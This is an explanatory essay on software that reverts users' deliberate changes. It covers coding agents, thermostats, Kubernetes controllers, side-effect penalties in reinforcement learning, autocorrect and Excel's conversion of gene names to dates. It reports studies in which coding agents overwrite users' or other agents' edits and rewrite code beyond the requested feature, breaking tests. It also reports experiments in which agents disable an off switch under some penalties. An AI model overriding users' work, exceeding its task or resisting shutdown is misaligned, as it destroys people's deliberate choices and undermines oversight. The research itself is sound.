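# When AI assistants undo the deliberate actions of their own users

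## What does it mean for a machine to undo something its user did on purpose?

A reversion occurs when a system restores an earlier state after a user has changed it, whether or not the system had information about the change. Computer systems often do this. Autocorrect replaces a word someone has just typed, a thermostat returns a room to its programmed temperature, an autopilot may steer against the pilot's hand on the controls, and AI agents that write software also revert changes. A reversion is welcome, and often goes unnoticed, when the user made an error, but it thwarts the user when the change was deliberate.

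Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to write the configuration file for a program that fetches reports from a server. One line sets a timeout, so that the program gives up if the server has not answered within 30 seconds. The programmer knows that the largest reports take about 45 seconds, so she changes the timeout to 60 and saves the file, without telling the agent. She then asks it for an unrelated feature, an option to export the reports as a spreadsheet. The agent writes the export code, adds a setting for it to the configuration file, and correctly tells her that the feature works. But it has also changed the timeout back to 30 seconds, which she discovers some days later when a large report fails.

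Users describe much the same sequence in *Annoying agent behavior*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, and in *Manual Code Edits Lost Between Agent Prompts*, a complaint about another editor, Qoder. The opportunity for it arises often. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had changed the project's files in 59.0% of the real coding sessions they analysed.

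### What happens between the two requests

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools, over many steps. The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and runs the commands in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file's contents. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again, until the model replies to the user. When the user writes her next message, the harness sends all the earlier messages, calls and results with it.

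After the first request, the conversation contains a line with the value 30, because the agent wrote it. The programmer's edit changes the file on her disk but not the conversation. Unless the model reads the file again or the harness reports the edit, 30 is the only value the model has received. The conversation's length is also limited by the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can handle in a single call, counting both input and output. When a long conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which may omit the changed number even if someone had mentioned it.

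Programmers guard against lost work with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project. In Git, the best-known such program, committing stores a snapshot of the project's files. According to Git's manual, a committed snapshot is very difficult to lose, but changes can go missing before they are committed. Our programmer saved the file but did not commit it, so her 60 is an uncommitted change, and a program that writes over the file may destroy the only copy. If she had committed it, she could get it back, though she would still have to notice that it was gone. But the commands that recover an old version of a file can also write that version over newer work, and an agent can run them as easily as a person can.

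### Slips, mistakes and deliberate changes

Whether the agent did any harm depends on how the 60 got there. A deliberate change is one the user meant to make, whether or not it was wise. Its opposite is a slip, which the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined in *Categorization of Action Slips*, after studying roughly 1,000 incidents, as the performance of an action that was not what the person intended. He describes setting out for the fish store along a route almost the same as his route home, missing the turn, and arriving home without fish. In another example, a text editor has two modes, which determine what the same input does. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. The editor executed the commands correctly, but any user would have preferred that it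 hadn't.

Norman kept errors of judgement, such as choosing the wrong goal or solving a problem badly, out of the class of slips. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, covers both in one classification. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary. If they intended to act but the action did not go as planned, it was a slip, or a lapse if memory was at fault. If the action went as planned but did not achieve what the person wanted, it was probably a mistake, which is an action carried out as intended but based on a wrong belief or plan. In one of Reason's medical examples, a physician makes a slip by writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. In another, a physician makes a mistake by using the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney trouble, although she writes the number she intended to write.

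A user changing a timeout can make a slip or a mistake. If she means 60 and types 600, she has slipped. If she doubles the timeout to 60 because she thinks the server is slow, when the program actually has the wrong address for it, she has made a mistake and will wait twice as long for the same failure. That change is still deliberate because she meant to make it, whether or not it was a good idea.

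Undoing the slip helps the user. Norman observes that people catch many of their own slips in the act, so a system that turns 600 into 60 does what she would probably have done a moment later. Undoing a well-founded deliberate change harms her, because she has to discover the loss, work out what caused it and do the work again. It is harder to judge whether undoing a mistake helps her. Restoring the 30 might leave her slightly better off, but it also takes away a decision she made, and the system, rather than the user, could easily be wrong about the server. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reprints, Reason writes that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, and that "even when detected they can be a matter of debate." Asking the user would reveal a slip, because she would say at once that she never meant 600. But a mistaken user and a well-informed one would both say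 they meant 60, so telling them apart requires evidence about the server.

Tan and colleagues tested this hard case. While an agent was repairing a bug, they applied a small, plausible edit to the code it was working on, with a message presenting the edit as the user's. They had checked beforehand that the tests still failed when the known correct fix was added on top of each edit. The agent therefore had to rework the user's apparent edit to complete the repair the user had asked for. The share of bugs repaired fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. It barely changed in a comparison run with harmless edits on seven of the models, so interruption alone does not explain the drop. Among the repairs that succeeded without the edit and failed with it, 63.3% ended with the conflicting code still in place. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 more often replaced the user's code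 with something that was also wrong (37.9% of its failures) than kept the conflict (17.2%).

This experiment is built so that an agent fails if it leaves the user's code alone, whereas in the timeout case it fails if it doesn't. A blanket rule, whether "never touch the user's changes" or "always fix what looks wrong", therefore passes only one of the two. Because the simulated user never had a good reason for the edit, the experiment cannot show how often the same agents would overrule a user who was right.

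### Four causes of the same result

Suppose again that the 60 was deliberate and correct. Someone who looks at the file afterwards sees only that 60 has become 30, and at least four quite different causes could have produced that. (To say that a system "knew" of a change means here only that information about the change had reached it.)

The system may not have detected the user's change. This is the most likely reading of the story above, in which the agent writes the file out again from the text in its conversation. Programmers call this a lost update: one writer's change disappears because another writer saved from an older copy. Two people with copies of the same document can do this to each other without a language model. The agent's write is also an overwrite, meaning that it replaces a user's change without the system having taken account of it. Overwrites and reversions overlap but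 are not the same. If the agent had put in 45, the user's 60 would still have been lost, but the file would not have returned to an earlier state.

The system may instead have known of the change and judged it an error. More information does not fix this and can make it worse. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had two agents edit the same code in turn, each with a request that the other did not see. The second agent saw either the current files alone or the files and the history of the first agent's edits. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, one agent overwrote the other's work in 15% of handoffs without the history and 30% with it. The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents that saw the history often compared the labelled edits with their own request and replaced them as incorrect attempts at it, whereas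 agents without it sometimes built on the same code as an existing part of the program. The edits came from another agent, so the percentages may not carry over to changes made by a human user. Still, they are evidence against assuming that an agent would keep the 60 if it could see that someone had put it there.

A third possibility is that the system holds a fixed target and restores it without assessing the change. Argo CD is a tool that keeps the software on a group of servers in line with a description stored in Git. If its optional self-healing setting is on and an engineer changes a value on the running system from the 30 in the description to 60, the tool changes it back to 30. Thermostats and other feedback controllers work the same way. Coding agents can get such a target from an instruction file, where a team writes down conventions for the agent to follow. Xu and Wu (2026), in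 *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. They had two agents, Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, add a feature to each project.

In 90.1% of the choices between the two conventions, the agents followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and still mostly followed the file, so ignorance can't explain its choices. When Xu and Wu left the file as it was and added one sentence elsewhere in the agents' instructions, giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The added sentence changed which convention the agents were aiming to follow. In the same way, an agent could undo our programmer's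 60-second timeout because of a line about 30-second timeouts that she wrote six months ago and has forgotten.

Finally, the system may serve someone else's purpose. A company might instruct its agents to hold every timeout at 30 seconds so that no single program ties up a shared server. An agent that restores the 30 is then doing what the company wants, though it undoes the programmer's change. Harnesses allow for such instructions. In Bolin's account, every item in the prompt has a role, and priority decreases from system to developer to user to assistant. The other party can also be a colleague. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, the agents stood in for those of two separate programmers. Overwriting occurred in 23% of handoffs where the two requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, and in 5% where the requests complemented each other. Every incompatible case had a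 solution that would have satisfied both people.

These causes can combine. An agent that has only one person's request will tend to treat another person's work as a failed attempt at that request, so it judges the work to be an error because it is serving somebody else. The causes are still worth separating, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Telling the agent about the edit deals only with ignorance. According to a reply to a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, the agent there already receives a list of the user's manual edits and an instruction to respect them, but the instruction is "a guideline, not a hard rule". If the agent is restoring a fixed target, the user has to find the target and change it, and if the 30 is company policy, she has to raise it with the company.

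### Refusals and unrequested work

An agent can also frustrate its user by refusing. If the programmer asks for a timeout of 60 and the agent declines, she knows the file hasn't changed and can type the number herself. A reversion undoes her edit after she has made it, often without notice. This makes it an automation surprise, the term Woods and Sarter (1998) use in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* for automation doing something its operator did not expect.

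Doing unrequested work is different from undoing a user's choice. Suppose the agent, asked only for the spreadsheet export, also adds code that retries failed downloads. The programmer may resent having to read and remove it, but nothing she chose has disappeared. Unrequested work can also undo a choice, however. In 20 of its 80 runs with the outdated instruction file and no added sentence, Codex CLI went beyond the feature that Xu and Wu had requested and rewrote existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from existing files, and in 17 of them the project's original tests then failed. In a real project where a team had moved to the newer convention on purpose, the rewrite would have undone the team's decision.

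## Why do thermostats and other controllers push back against a person's changes?

A system that restores a fixed target can undo a person's change without assessing it. The most familiar example is the thermostat. It is a feedback controller, a device that repeatedly measures a quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen value, called the set point. The thermostat subtracts the room's temperature from the set point to get the error, then turns the heating on or off to reduce the error.

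Suppose the set point is 20 degrees and someone who feels too warm opens a window. The room cools below 20 degrees, so the heating comes on. The person wanted a cooler room, but the thermostat measures only temperature, so it can't distinguish a window opened on purpose from one left open by mistake. It responds to the person's decision as it would to a cold wind. Engineers call both disturbances, meaning anything other than the controller's own action that changes the quantity it controls.

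### How much of the change survives

A simple model shows how strongly a controller resists. Let y be the room's deviation from the set point, in degrees. Let u be the effect of any heating or cooling beyond what normally keeps the room at the set point, and let d be the disturbance, measured by how far it would eventually move the temperature if the controller did nothing. Then

τ · dy/dt = −y + u + d

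where τ is a time constant that describes how slowly the room responds. A proportional controller pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size, so u = −K·y, where the number K is the gain. Substituting this gives

τ · dy/dt = −(1 + K)·y + d

The temperature settles when dy/dt is zero, which happens at y = d/(1 + K). If K is 9 and the open window would have cooled the room by 5 degrees, the room ends up only 0.5 degrees cooler. The controller has cancelled nine tenths of the change the person made. The temperature also settles faster, because the controller shortens the effective time constant from τ to τ/(1 + K), here a tenth of τ.

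Many controllers cancel the rest too, by means of integral action. They add up the deviation over time and push against the running total as well as the current value. As long as any deviation remains, the total keeps growing and so does the push. The temperature can therefore settle only where y is zero, and at that point u = −d, so the heating exactly offsets the window. The person has changed the fuel bill and nothing else. (A real heater has a maximum output, so a big enough window still wins. A household thermostat that only switches the heating on and off doesn't follow these formulas exactly, but it also holds the room within a narrow band.)

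Now suppose the person leaves the window shut and turns the dial down by 5 degrees. If r is the change in set point and y is the deviation from the old one, the controller's rule becomes u = K·(r − y), and the room settles at (K·r + d)/(1 + K). With K at 9 and no disturbance, the room cools by 4.5 degrees, or by the full 5 with integral action. The person wants a cooler room in both cases, but without integral action the dial cools it nine times as much as the window does, because the controller treats only the dial as an instruction. Likewise, a pilot's push on the controls can act as a disturbance to an autopilot that is holding an altitude.

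This is hard to call a defect. Most disturbances aren't deliberate, and a thermostat that reset its target to match every change in temperature would never turn on the heat.

### When something else also moves the set point

A person can always turn the dial on a thermostat, but their setting lasts only if nothing else changes the set point. A programmable thermostat also changes it on a schedule, and on a learning thermostat, software writes that schedule.

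The Nest, released in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a schedule in about a week from the temperatures its users chose, then kept adapting it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to an energy-saving temperature. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 users in 19 households, and the main user in ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

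One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. The Nest learned the lower setting as part of the routine. After several such experiences, he felt he had lost control of the thermostat and was considering removing it. Another user, who wanted an evening setting of 75°F to last the night, had the opposite complaint: "Don't turn it back to something else."

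Both users had changed the set point, the one input that a thermostat is supposed to follow, but the Nest had no information about how long the change should last. Turning the dial can mean "for an hour", "tonight" or "from now on", and the version that Yang and Newman studied gave users no convenient way to indicate which. Changing how fast it learned would not have satisfied both users. Giving more weight to a single adjustment would make it learn visitors' preferences more often, while giving less would bring back the old schedule more often after a user had really changed their mind.

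Users found ways around this. One erased the schedule and then made at most three adjustments a day, so that the Nest would have less to learn. Another was working at home when the Nest registered him as out and let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours in case that hadn't worked. Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought the Nest learned their settings well enough, many of whom had regular habits, and eight who thought the learning worked badly. The participants were mostly well-off technology enthusiasts using the first version of the product, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

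Yang and Newman proposed that the thermostat learn from every adjustment except those the user marks as exceptions. But they noted that people may not know at the time whether an adjustment is an exception.

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, gave thermostats to 30 British households for a four-week trial in which the price of energy changed every half hour. Each household started with £100 and kept whatever it did not spend on heating. Ten households set a temperature for each price themselves. The other twenty had designs that learned their preferred temperature at each price from their adjustments.

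In one learning design, the thermostat kept a user's adjustment for an hour, with a countdown on the screen, then returned to the temperature it had learned for the current price. In the other, it treated each button press as noisy evidence of the user's preference, so a user might have to press several times to move the set point by half a degree (one woman counted four presses).

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the thermostat estimates what a user likes by averaging their past choices. If the average of n choices is m, a new choice x moves it to m + (x − m)/(n + 1). After nine earlier choices, a request for 5 degrees above the average moves the estimate by only 0.5, the same change the open window produced against a gain of 9. Repeating the request moves the estimate closer to the requested temperature, because each request counts as data, whereas opening the same window again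 has no further effect.

Most of the people Alan and colleagues interviewed felt in control of their heating. There were no significant differences between the designs in how people used them, though with ten households per design the study could have missed even large ones. People complained that the learning took account only of price, when they also cared about the weather, the time of day and whether they were cooking. One woman recalled thinking, "Hell no. It's too hot!" when she came home to an overheated house.

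All three designs also had a boost button, which ran the heating for an hour without affecting what the thermostat learned. The researchers meant it to mark exceptions, and people used it that way, for instance on unusually cold mornings. But it could only add heat, so it would not have helped the man with the pregnant daughter.

Even when a thermostat doesn't learn, a person's earlier instruction can get in the way of a later one. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,385 California households to keep their old thermostat or receive a free smart one, which followed a schedule the users wrote themselves. In logs from 372 of the homes with the smart thermostat, people overrode their own schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. The smart thermostats lowered electricity use by an estimated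 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.70%, but neither effect was statistically significant. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas.

Brandon and colleagues think the overrides probably explain the missing savings. To someone in a cold bedroom, though, an override is a deliberate correction to an outdated schedule. The thermostat was designed to favour saving energy. When an override used less energy than the schedule, a prompt let the user make it permanent, which made such changes easier to keep. Nest went further with a feature that altered the schedule on its own. According to the company's own account, *Seasonal Savings* (Nest Labs, 2013), the feature shifted the temperatures over several weeks until the schedule used 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Users could change the temperatures back at any time, but only if they noticed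 the shift.

Overriding a thermostat doesn't always mean that a person thinks its schedule is wrong. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, warns in a research summary that people use overrides in very different ways and that simple analyses of them can mislead. Only a small subset of the users in that research kept their thermostat permanently overridden and never changed the set point.

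### Software that restores a declared state

Engineers run large groups of servers with the same kind of loop. Kubernetes is an open-source system that keeps programs running across such a group. *Controllers*, the page of its manual that explains the principle, uses a room thermostat as its first example. A user writes down the desired state, such as three running copies of a program. A controller compares this with what is actually running and starts or stops copies until the two match. If a copy crashes, the controller starts another without anyone having to intervene. It also starts another if an engineer deliberately shuts one down because it is corrupting data, since in both cases it detects two copies where the user specified three.

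The engineer can get two copies by editing the specification, which is the set point here. But suppose the team also uses Argo CD with self-healing on, as in the timeout example. Argo CD's set point is the description in Git, so the edit is a new set point for the Kubernetes controller but a disturbance for Argo CD. The controller begins to carry out the edit, and Argo CD restores the old specification, within seconds according to a tutorial by iximiuz Labs. To make the change last, the engineer has to change the set point of the outermost loop, which is the description in Git.

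Kubernetes can also record who set each value. Under its older method of applying changes, which runs on the user's own computer, a person or script keeps a file of settings and sends it to the cluster. If somebody else has since changed one of the values, the file's owner can't tell whether applying it again will overwrite that change, which is another example of the lost update. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes the newer method, in which the server keeps a list of who manages each field.

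Suppose the programmer's timeout is one of these fields. A deployment script applies a file with the value 30, and the server lists the script as the field's manager. The programmer then edits the value directly to 60, which makes her the manager. When the script next applies its old file, the server finds that the value differs and that somebody else manages the field, so it rejects the request, reports a conflict, and leaves the value at 60. Whoever runs the script can force the change, which restores the 30 and makes the script the sole manager. They can instead delete the timeout from their file, which leaves the 60 alone and gives up the script's claim to the field. Or they can change their file to 60 and share management of the field with her.

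A thermostat has no record like this. Nobody can tell from the record whether the programmer meant what she typed, and a 600 typed by mistake would get the same protection as the 60. But a mistake does little harm here, because the conflict makes somebody look at the value before anything overwrites it.

The protection has several gaps. It applies only when the second writer uses the new method, because conflicts never cause an ordinary update to fail. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, still uses the older method unless the user asks for the new one, according to support.tools, an engineering blog. Even then, kubectl identifies every user as "kubectl" by default, so the server cannot tell two colleagues apart unless they choose different names. The protection also needs an ownership record for every object. Kubernetes (2020) acknowledged that most objects had none before version 1.18,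 because the server tracked only those that someone had already changed with the new method.

The gap that matters most for reversions is one the manual recommends. It strongly advises developers to make their controllers force every conflict over objects the controllers own and manage, since a program might be unable to resolve the conflict. This is sensible, because a controller that stopped at every conflict might leave a failed service down all night. But it also means that the controllers most likely to revert a person's edit will ignore the conflict warning.

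Even giving up control of a field takes some care. Suppose a user has asked for three copies of a program and then turns on an autoscaler, which adjusts the number to match demand. If the user deletes the old number from their file before the autoscaler has written its own, the server resets the field to its default of one copy, which could cripple a busy service. A self-healing tool such as Argo CD can cause the opposite problem by repeatedly restoring the old number after the autoscaler changes it. Argo CD has an option to ignore differences in fields that belong to particular managers, but someone must list those managers in advance.

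### An agent that protects the state it started in

Some AI safety researchers ran into the same fault while trying to make agents less disruptive. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent will walk straight through a vase that stands in its way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects, so that at each step the agent receives

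task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from some baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that this choice can give the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things.

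Their test takes place in a small grid that represents a sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can go around the belt, or step onto the dish's square and knock the dish off. Both routes take the same number of steps, and the dish has nothing to do with the task. The researchers call knocking the dish off "interference".

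They tried three ways of measuring deviation. Relative reachability considers every possible state of the grid and asks how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, the sum runs over each state s in S, and R is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when s is easier to reach. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no state with the sushi intact can be reached. The agent is penalized for this loss relative to the starting state, even though the person ate the sushi. Knocking the dish off the belt prevents the loss. Since the two routes are otherwise equal, even a tiny penalty makes the agent choose the one that knocks the dish off.

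A score of 1 meant that the agent reached the goal and left the sushi alone, and 0 meant that it interfered. Without any penalty the agent scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, two penalties meant to prevent disruption made the agent more disruptive. It scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. The third measure, which looks only at whether the agent can get back to the baseline, did not cause interference, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice.

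The researchers then replaced the starting state with an inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it, and all three measures scored close to 1. Likewise, the programmer's timeout of 60 counts as damage if the baseline is the file at the start of the session, but under an inaction baseline it is the expected value. To use the inaction baseline, however, the agent needs to have found out about her edit.

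Using inaction as the baseline caused a different kind of reversion. In a second test, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

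The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is therefore penalised for each change once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the change later. This baseline passed both tests with every measure. In a third test, where the agent had to push a box out of the way, the measure based on returning to the baseline failed again because it penalised every irreversible move equally. Only relative reachability and attainable utility, combined with stepwise inaction, did well on all three tests with every variant of the formula.

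These experiments show that a badly chosen penalty creates the incentive. They cannot show how often a deployed system would act on it, because the worlds were tiny and the agents had a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing. In a further test, the choice of baseline also affected whether the agent let a person switch it off. Penalties based on the starting state kept the agent from disabling its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled it under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that count only losses.

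Krakovna and colleagues also point out that "doing nothing" is hard to define. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. If its actions are then compared with that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee all over the seats.

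## How do autocorrect, spreadsheets and code formatters decide that input is wrong?

When a person finishes a word, autocorrect compares it with other words they might have meant and replaces it if one of those seems more probable. Spreadsheets and code formatters also rewrite what people enter, but mostly by fixed rules, without estimating what the person meant.

### How a keyboard picks a word

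Engineers treat typing as a message sent through a noisy channel. The user intends a word w, an unsteady thumb distorts it, and the keyboard receives some input x. The keyboard needs the word that is most probable given the input, so it has to maximise P(w | x). Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that software can estimate:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) · P(w) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every candidate word, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dropping it leaves the noisy-channel rule, which picks the w that maximises P(x | w) · P(w). *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) gives the rule in this form and likens it to the fundamental equation of speech recognition. The first factor is the probability of the input x if the user meant w. The second, called the prior, is the probability that the user would mean w, before taking the input into account.

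Suppose someone types Seren, a Welsh girls' name, and means it. Say that a person who means Seren types it correctly with probability 0.95, and that a person who means "seven" types "seren" by accident with probability 0.002. In general English the name makes up one word in ten million and "seven" one in ten thousand. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) The scores are:

Seren: 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.95 × 10⁻⁷

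seven: 0.002 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁷

"Seven" comes out about twice as likely as the name, so the keyboard replaces the name, even though the user hit every key she meant to hit. If these are the only two candidates, the replacement will be wrong about one time in three by the keyboard's own estimates. The rule picks the likelier word however narrow the margin. It ignores how annoying each kind of error is, so a designer who wants a more cautious keyboard has to change the rule, for instance by requiring odds of 10 to 1 before replacing a word.

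Now suppose that Seren is the user's daughter, and that the name's prior on this phone is 10⁻⁵. With the same typing, the name's score rises to 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, and it beats "seven" by about 47 to 1. It would have won with any prior above about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is slightly more than twice its prior in general English. The drawback is that when this user means "seven" but types "seren", the keyboard will leave the mistake in her message.

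A touchscreen keyboard works from the coordinates of each tap. Its spatial model typically puts a bell curve around the centre of each key, so a tap at distance d from the centre gets a score proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ describes how widely people's taps scatter. If σ is 0.4 of a key's width, a tap in the exact centre of a key favours that key over its neighbour by exp(1/0.32), or about 23 to 1. The keyboard therefore overrides even a perfectly aimed tap if its language model favours the neighbouring letter by more than 23 to 1, given the rest of the sentence.

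*Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024) reports that, in its own decoder, a strong enough signal from the language model could override an accurate tap. To address this, the researchers handled taps near a key's centre separately and narrowed the set of keys the decoder could choose from, in one case from 28 to 7. It is harder to establish how often commercial keyboards override their users. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017), which describes a decoder built for production use, notes that published research and data on mobile keyboards are very limited.

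### What a keyboard can learn from its user

The phone in the example could get the higher prior by counting the words its user types. Suppose it blends word frequencies from general English, weighted 0.9, with those from her own writing, weighted 0.1. If the name is 5 of the last 50,000 words she typed, its frequency in her writing is 10⁻⁴, and its blended frequency is about 10⁻⁵. A personal dictionary can do the same job faster, because adding a word immediately marks it as one she uses.

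Using word counts to detect errors goes wrong if the software counts its own corrections. When a keyboard that learns from finished messages changes "Seren" to "seven" and the user doesn't notice, it records another "seven" and becomes more likely to make the same change again.

The undo gesture helps to break this circle. On many phones, a user can restore the word she typed by pressing backspace or tapping the word just after the correction. Suppose users undo 1% of right corrections and 70% of wrong ones, because they miss the rest. An undo then multiplies the odds that the user meant the name by 70. In the first version of the example, a single undo raises those odds from about 1 to 2 to about 33 to 1. If she leaves the correction alone, the odds fall only to about 30% of what they were, since she may not have seen it. A keyboard should therefore give much more weight to an undo than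 to a correction that the user let stand.

### Whose words the software changes

Autocorrect's general estimate of which words are likely comes from what most people write, so its errors fall mainly on people whose names or language are uncommon in that text. In *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?*, Dhruti Shah (2024) recalls people addressing her as Dirty, Dorito and Duty.

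A British campaign called I Am Not A Typo has tried to count the names that autocorrect treats as mistakes. Cambrian News' *The Welsh names most commonly deemed typos by autocorrect* reports that Microsoft's UK English dictionary marked as misspelt 5,492 (41%) of the 13,532 names given to at least three babies in England and Wales in 2021. In Northern Ireland, the figure was 42% of names given in 2022, with more than half of boys' names and 36% of girls' names marked, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters* (2024).

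These percentages exaggerate the share of people affected, because each name counts once, however many children have it, and rare names are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. Among the 100 most common names for Welsh girls, the dictionary rejected seven, including Alys and Seren. The campaign tested a spelling dictionary, which underlines a name in red, and that does less damage than silently replacing it. A year later, BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect* reported that 43% of baby names still failed the test, though some famous names had entered the dictionaries. The campaign asked whether technology companies were favouring famous people. A system that learns from general text would favour them even if nobody intended it, because their names appear more often.

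The same arithmetic works against dialect words and mixed languages. The Scottish word "outwith", meaning outside, is common in Scotland but rare in English as a whole. A Spanish phrase in an English message can be spelled correctly and still get low priors if the keyboard is using only its English model. Adding every such word to everyone's dictionary would leave more real typos uncorrected, so personal priors are a better remedy when the phone has enough of the user's writing to estimate them.

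### Genes that became dates

Excel uses a cruder test than keyboard autocorrect does. By default, it converts any cell entry that can be read as a date or a number, without estimating how likely it is that the user meant one. For years, biologists who entered SEPT2 and MARCH1, then the official symbols for two human genes, got 2-Sep and 1-Mar. Excel also read the laboratory identifier 2310009E13 as a number in scientific notation. One published spreadsheet contained May-31 in place of the protein name "jun-1", apparently because the software had evaluated it as June minus one.

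Changing the cell's format afterwards does not restore the gene's name. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so when it converts SEPT2 to 2 September 2006, it saves the number 38962. A user who then switches the column to text sees that number.

Researchers first described Excel's conversion of gene names in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) screened the supplementary Excel files of 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. It found converted names in 704 (19.6%) of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else, such as an accession number, identified the original gene. The journal that published the 2004 warning had errors in 13.8% of its papers with gene lists.

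A script for finding gene names that Excel had converted to dates first looked for columns with at least five recognisable gene symbols in the top 20 rows, then searched those columns for dates. In noisy-channel terms, the neighbouring cells lowered the prior probability that an entry was meant to be a date. The same cells were available to Excel, but its conversion rule did not use them.

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked whether the wide publicity for the 2016 paper had helped. They screened genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, so the publicity had no visible effect. The rise from 19.6% to 30.9% doesn't mean researchers had become more careless, because the second survey covered hundreds of journals and its script also recognised the five-digit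 numbers. Those numbers accounted for 15.7% of a sample of damaged files. Leaving them out would lower the overall rate to roughly 26%, so the wider range of journals probably explains a good part of the difference.

A computer's language setting could also determine which gene names were converted to dates. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to Aug-02, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 converted to Jan-41, which makes sense only if the computer read "TAMM" as Finnish for January. The choice of program mattered too. Google Sheets left gene names unchanged in the 2016 tests but converted them in the 2021 tests, while LibreOffice did the reverse.

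Biologists adapted before the software did. In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns the official names of human genes, announced that it was changing symbols to avoid the conversion. The committee reports in *The importance of being the HGNC* that it changed 27 symbols after consulting the researchers who worked on the genes. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Many other species still had gene names that Excel turned into dates. Abeysooriya and colleagues put every gene name from a large database of animals, plants, fungi and protists into Excel and got 1,544 dates, from 104 groups of organisms.

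Old gene symbols also remain in old data. *Gene Updater*, which introduces a repair tool for damaged lists, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene symbols (34.6%, though the sample is small). The tool repaired most of them. It failed on files that contained Mar-01 or Mar-02 without further description of the gene, because Mar-01 could have been either MARCH1 or MARC1.

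In 2022, Microsoft began testing a setting to turn the conversions off. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) dates its general release to October 2023, nineteen years after the first report. Fifadra, a product manager on the Excel team, explains in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that users can choose separately whether Excel removes leading zeros, shortens long numbers, reads "E" as scientific notation or converts letters and digits to dates. Excel can also warn users before it converts numbers in a plain text file, and offer to open the file once without converting anything.

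The user still has to know that the setting exists, and it has no effect while a macro (a small program inside the spreadsheet) is running. The setting stores the entry as text, and Excel may then mark the cell with a green triangle to warn that a number stored as text is a possible error. So a user who has asked Excel to keep what she typed may then have to dismiss a warning about it.

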